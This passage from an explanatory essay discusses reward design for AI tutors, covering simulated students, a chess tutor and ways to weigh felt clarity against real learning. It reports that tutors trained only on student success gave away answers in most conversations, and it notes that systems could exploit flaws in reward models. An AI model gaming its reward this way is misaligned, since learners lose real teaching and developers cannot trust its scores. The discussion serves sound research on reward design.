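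Training on learners' results would take a great many learners, so researchers often simulate them. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a small language model tutor another one on math problems. After each conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times. The tutor's reward was

r = s + λ(p − 1).

Here s is the share of the student's answers that were correct, and p is 1 if all the AI judges approved of the teaching and 0 otherwise. The judges checked whether the tutor was helpful and avoided giving away the answer. The weight λ sets the penalty for bad teaching.

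Suppose one tutor gives away the answer and its student is then right 90 percent of the time, while another gives hints and its student is right 60 percent of the time. If λ, the penalty for giving away the answer, is 0, the first tutor's reward is 0.9 and the second's is 0.6. If λ is 0.75, the first tutor's reward falls to 0.15 and the second's stays at 0.6. The experiment showed the same trade-off.

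| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Even a moderate penalty prevented most of the cheating while keeping much of the improvement. But the student tried the same problem with the conversation still available, so its success doesn't show that it learned anything it could use elsewhere. A better reward would measure how well the student solves a similar problem without the conversation.

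A simulated student should also make the mistakes people make. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators on records of real learners. Their simulated chess players chose the real player's move 51 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for GPT-5.4 when told to imitate that player. The researchers then trained a chess tutor with a general version of the simulator. The tutor commented on a bad move, the simulator chose again, and the tutor earned a reward if a chess program rated the new move higher.

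Competitive chess players who rated the tutor's advice found no misleading factual errors in 90.5 percent of its comments, up from 75.7 percent before this training. Its average rating for guidance rose from 2.99 to 3.31 out of 5. A tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the simulated student scored 71.6 percent and 3.08 on the same measures. However, only the StudentSim tutor's reward also checked its style and whether it described the board correctly, so the simulator may not be the only reason it did better.

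The simulator may also be too easy to teach. The chess records contained players' original moves but not their responses to advice. A language model therefore wrote the advice used to train the simulator, and the best move was used as the player's response. The trained simulator found the best move after 91 percent of such advice, which doesn't show that a person would. Yang and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone played better chess after using the tutor.

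Adak and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Chung and colleagues combined an AI tutor with reinforcement learning to choose practice problems of suitable difficulty. After five months, high school students whose problems were chosen this way did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who had practiced in a fixed order. Exam results from real students are much stronger evidence of learning than a simulated student's next answer, but the study used reinforcement learning to choose problems, not to word explanations.

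### Training for clarity and learning together

The feeling of understanding still matters, because a reader who feels lost may stop reading. A chatbot user can leave at any time, unlike Harvard's students, who had to sit through the class. Some people also read about black holes or ancient Rome for pleasure, and a feeling of clarity may be most of what they want, as long as the explanation is true.

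A developer can account for people who leave by testing everyone who starts an explanation. Suppose that, out of 10, people who finish the short summary of the Moon's phases score 5, people who finish the exercise with the orange score 7, and people who give up on either score 3. If 90 percent finish the summary, the average for everyone who starts it is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. If 60 percent finish the exercise, its average is higher, at 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.4. But if only 40 percent finish it, its average falls to 4.6 and the summary does better. If the developer tested only people who finished, the exercise would seem better however many people gave up on it.

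Keeping people interested doesn't ensure that they learn, either. Adak and colleagues mention a tutoring system that students found more engaging than reading but that produced no significant short-term advantage in learning.

A practical reward could be the average test score of everyone who starts the lesson, minus a penalty if felt clarity falls below a minimum, such as 3.5 out of 5. The penalty would account for losses the test misses, such as a student who finishes one lesson but never comes back for the next. Above the minimum, extra felt clarity would not raise the reward, so training would not favor smoother explanations that teach less. The test questions should be new and hidden from the system, or it could raise scores by giving away the answers.

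Testing enough people is expensive. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the Harvard tests, developers would need about 75 readers for each explanation. For a difference half as large, they would need about 300. They couldn't run such tests on every explanation a model writes during training, but they could train one reward model to predict test scores and another to predict how clear an explanation feels. They would then need to test new readers from time to time, because training could exploit errors in either reward model.

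Developers who can collect only ratings could try asking readers to rate an explanation after they have answered a question about it or explained the idea in their own words. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less confident in their understanding after trying to explain things, so these later ratings may match real understanding more closely. Ratings taken beforehand would still help predict who will keep reading.

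Teachers can also change how people interpret difficulty. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining that active learning can feel less effective than it is. By the end of the semester, over 65 percent of students said they felt better about its effectiveness. Deslauriers and colleagues don't compare these students with any who missed the talk, so some might have felt better without it. An AI tutor could give a similar warning before a hard exercise, and its developers could test whether the warning keeps people from quitting by leaving it out for a random half of users.
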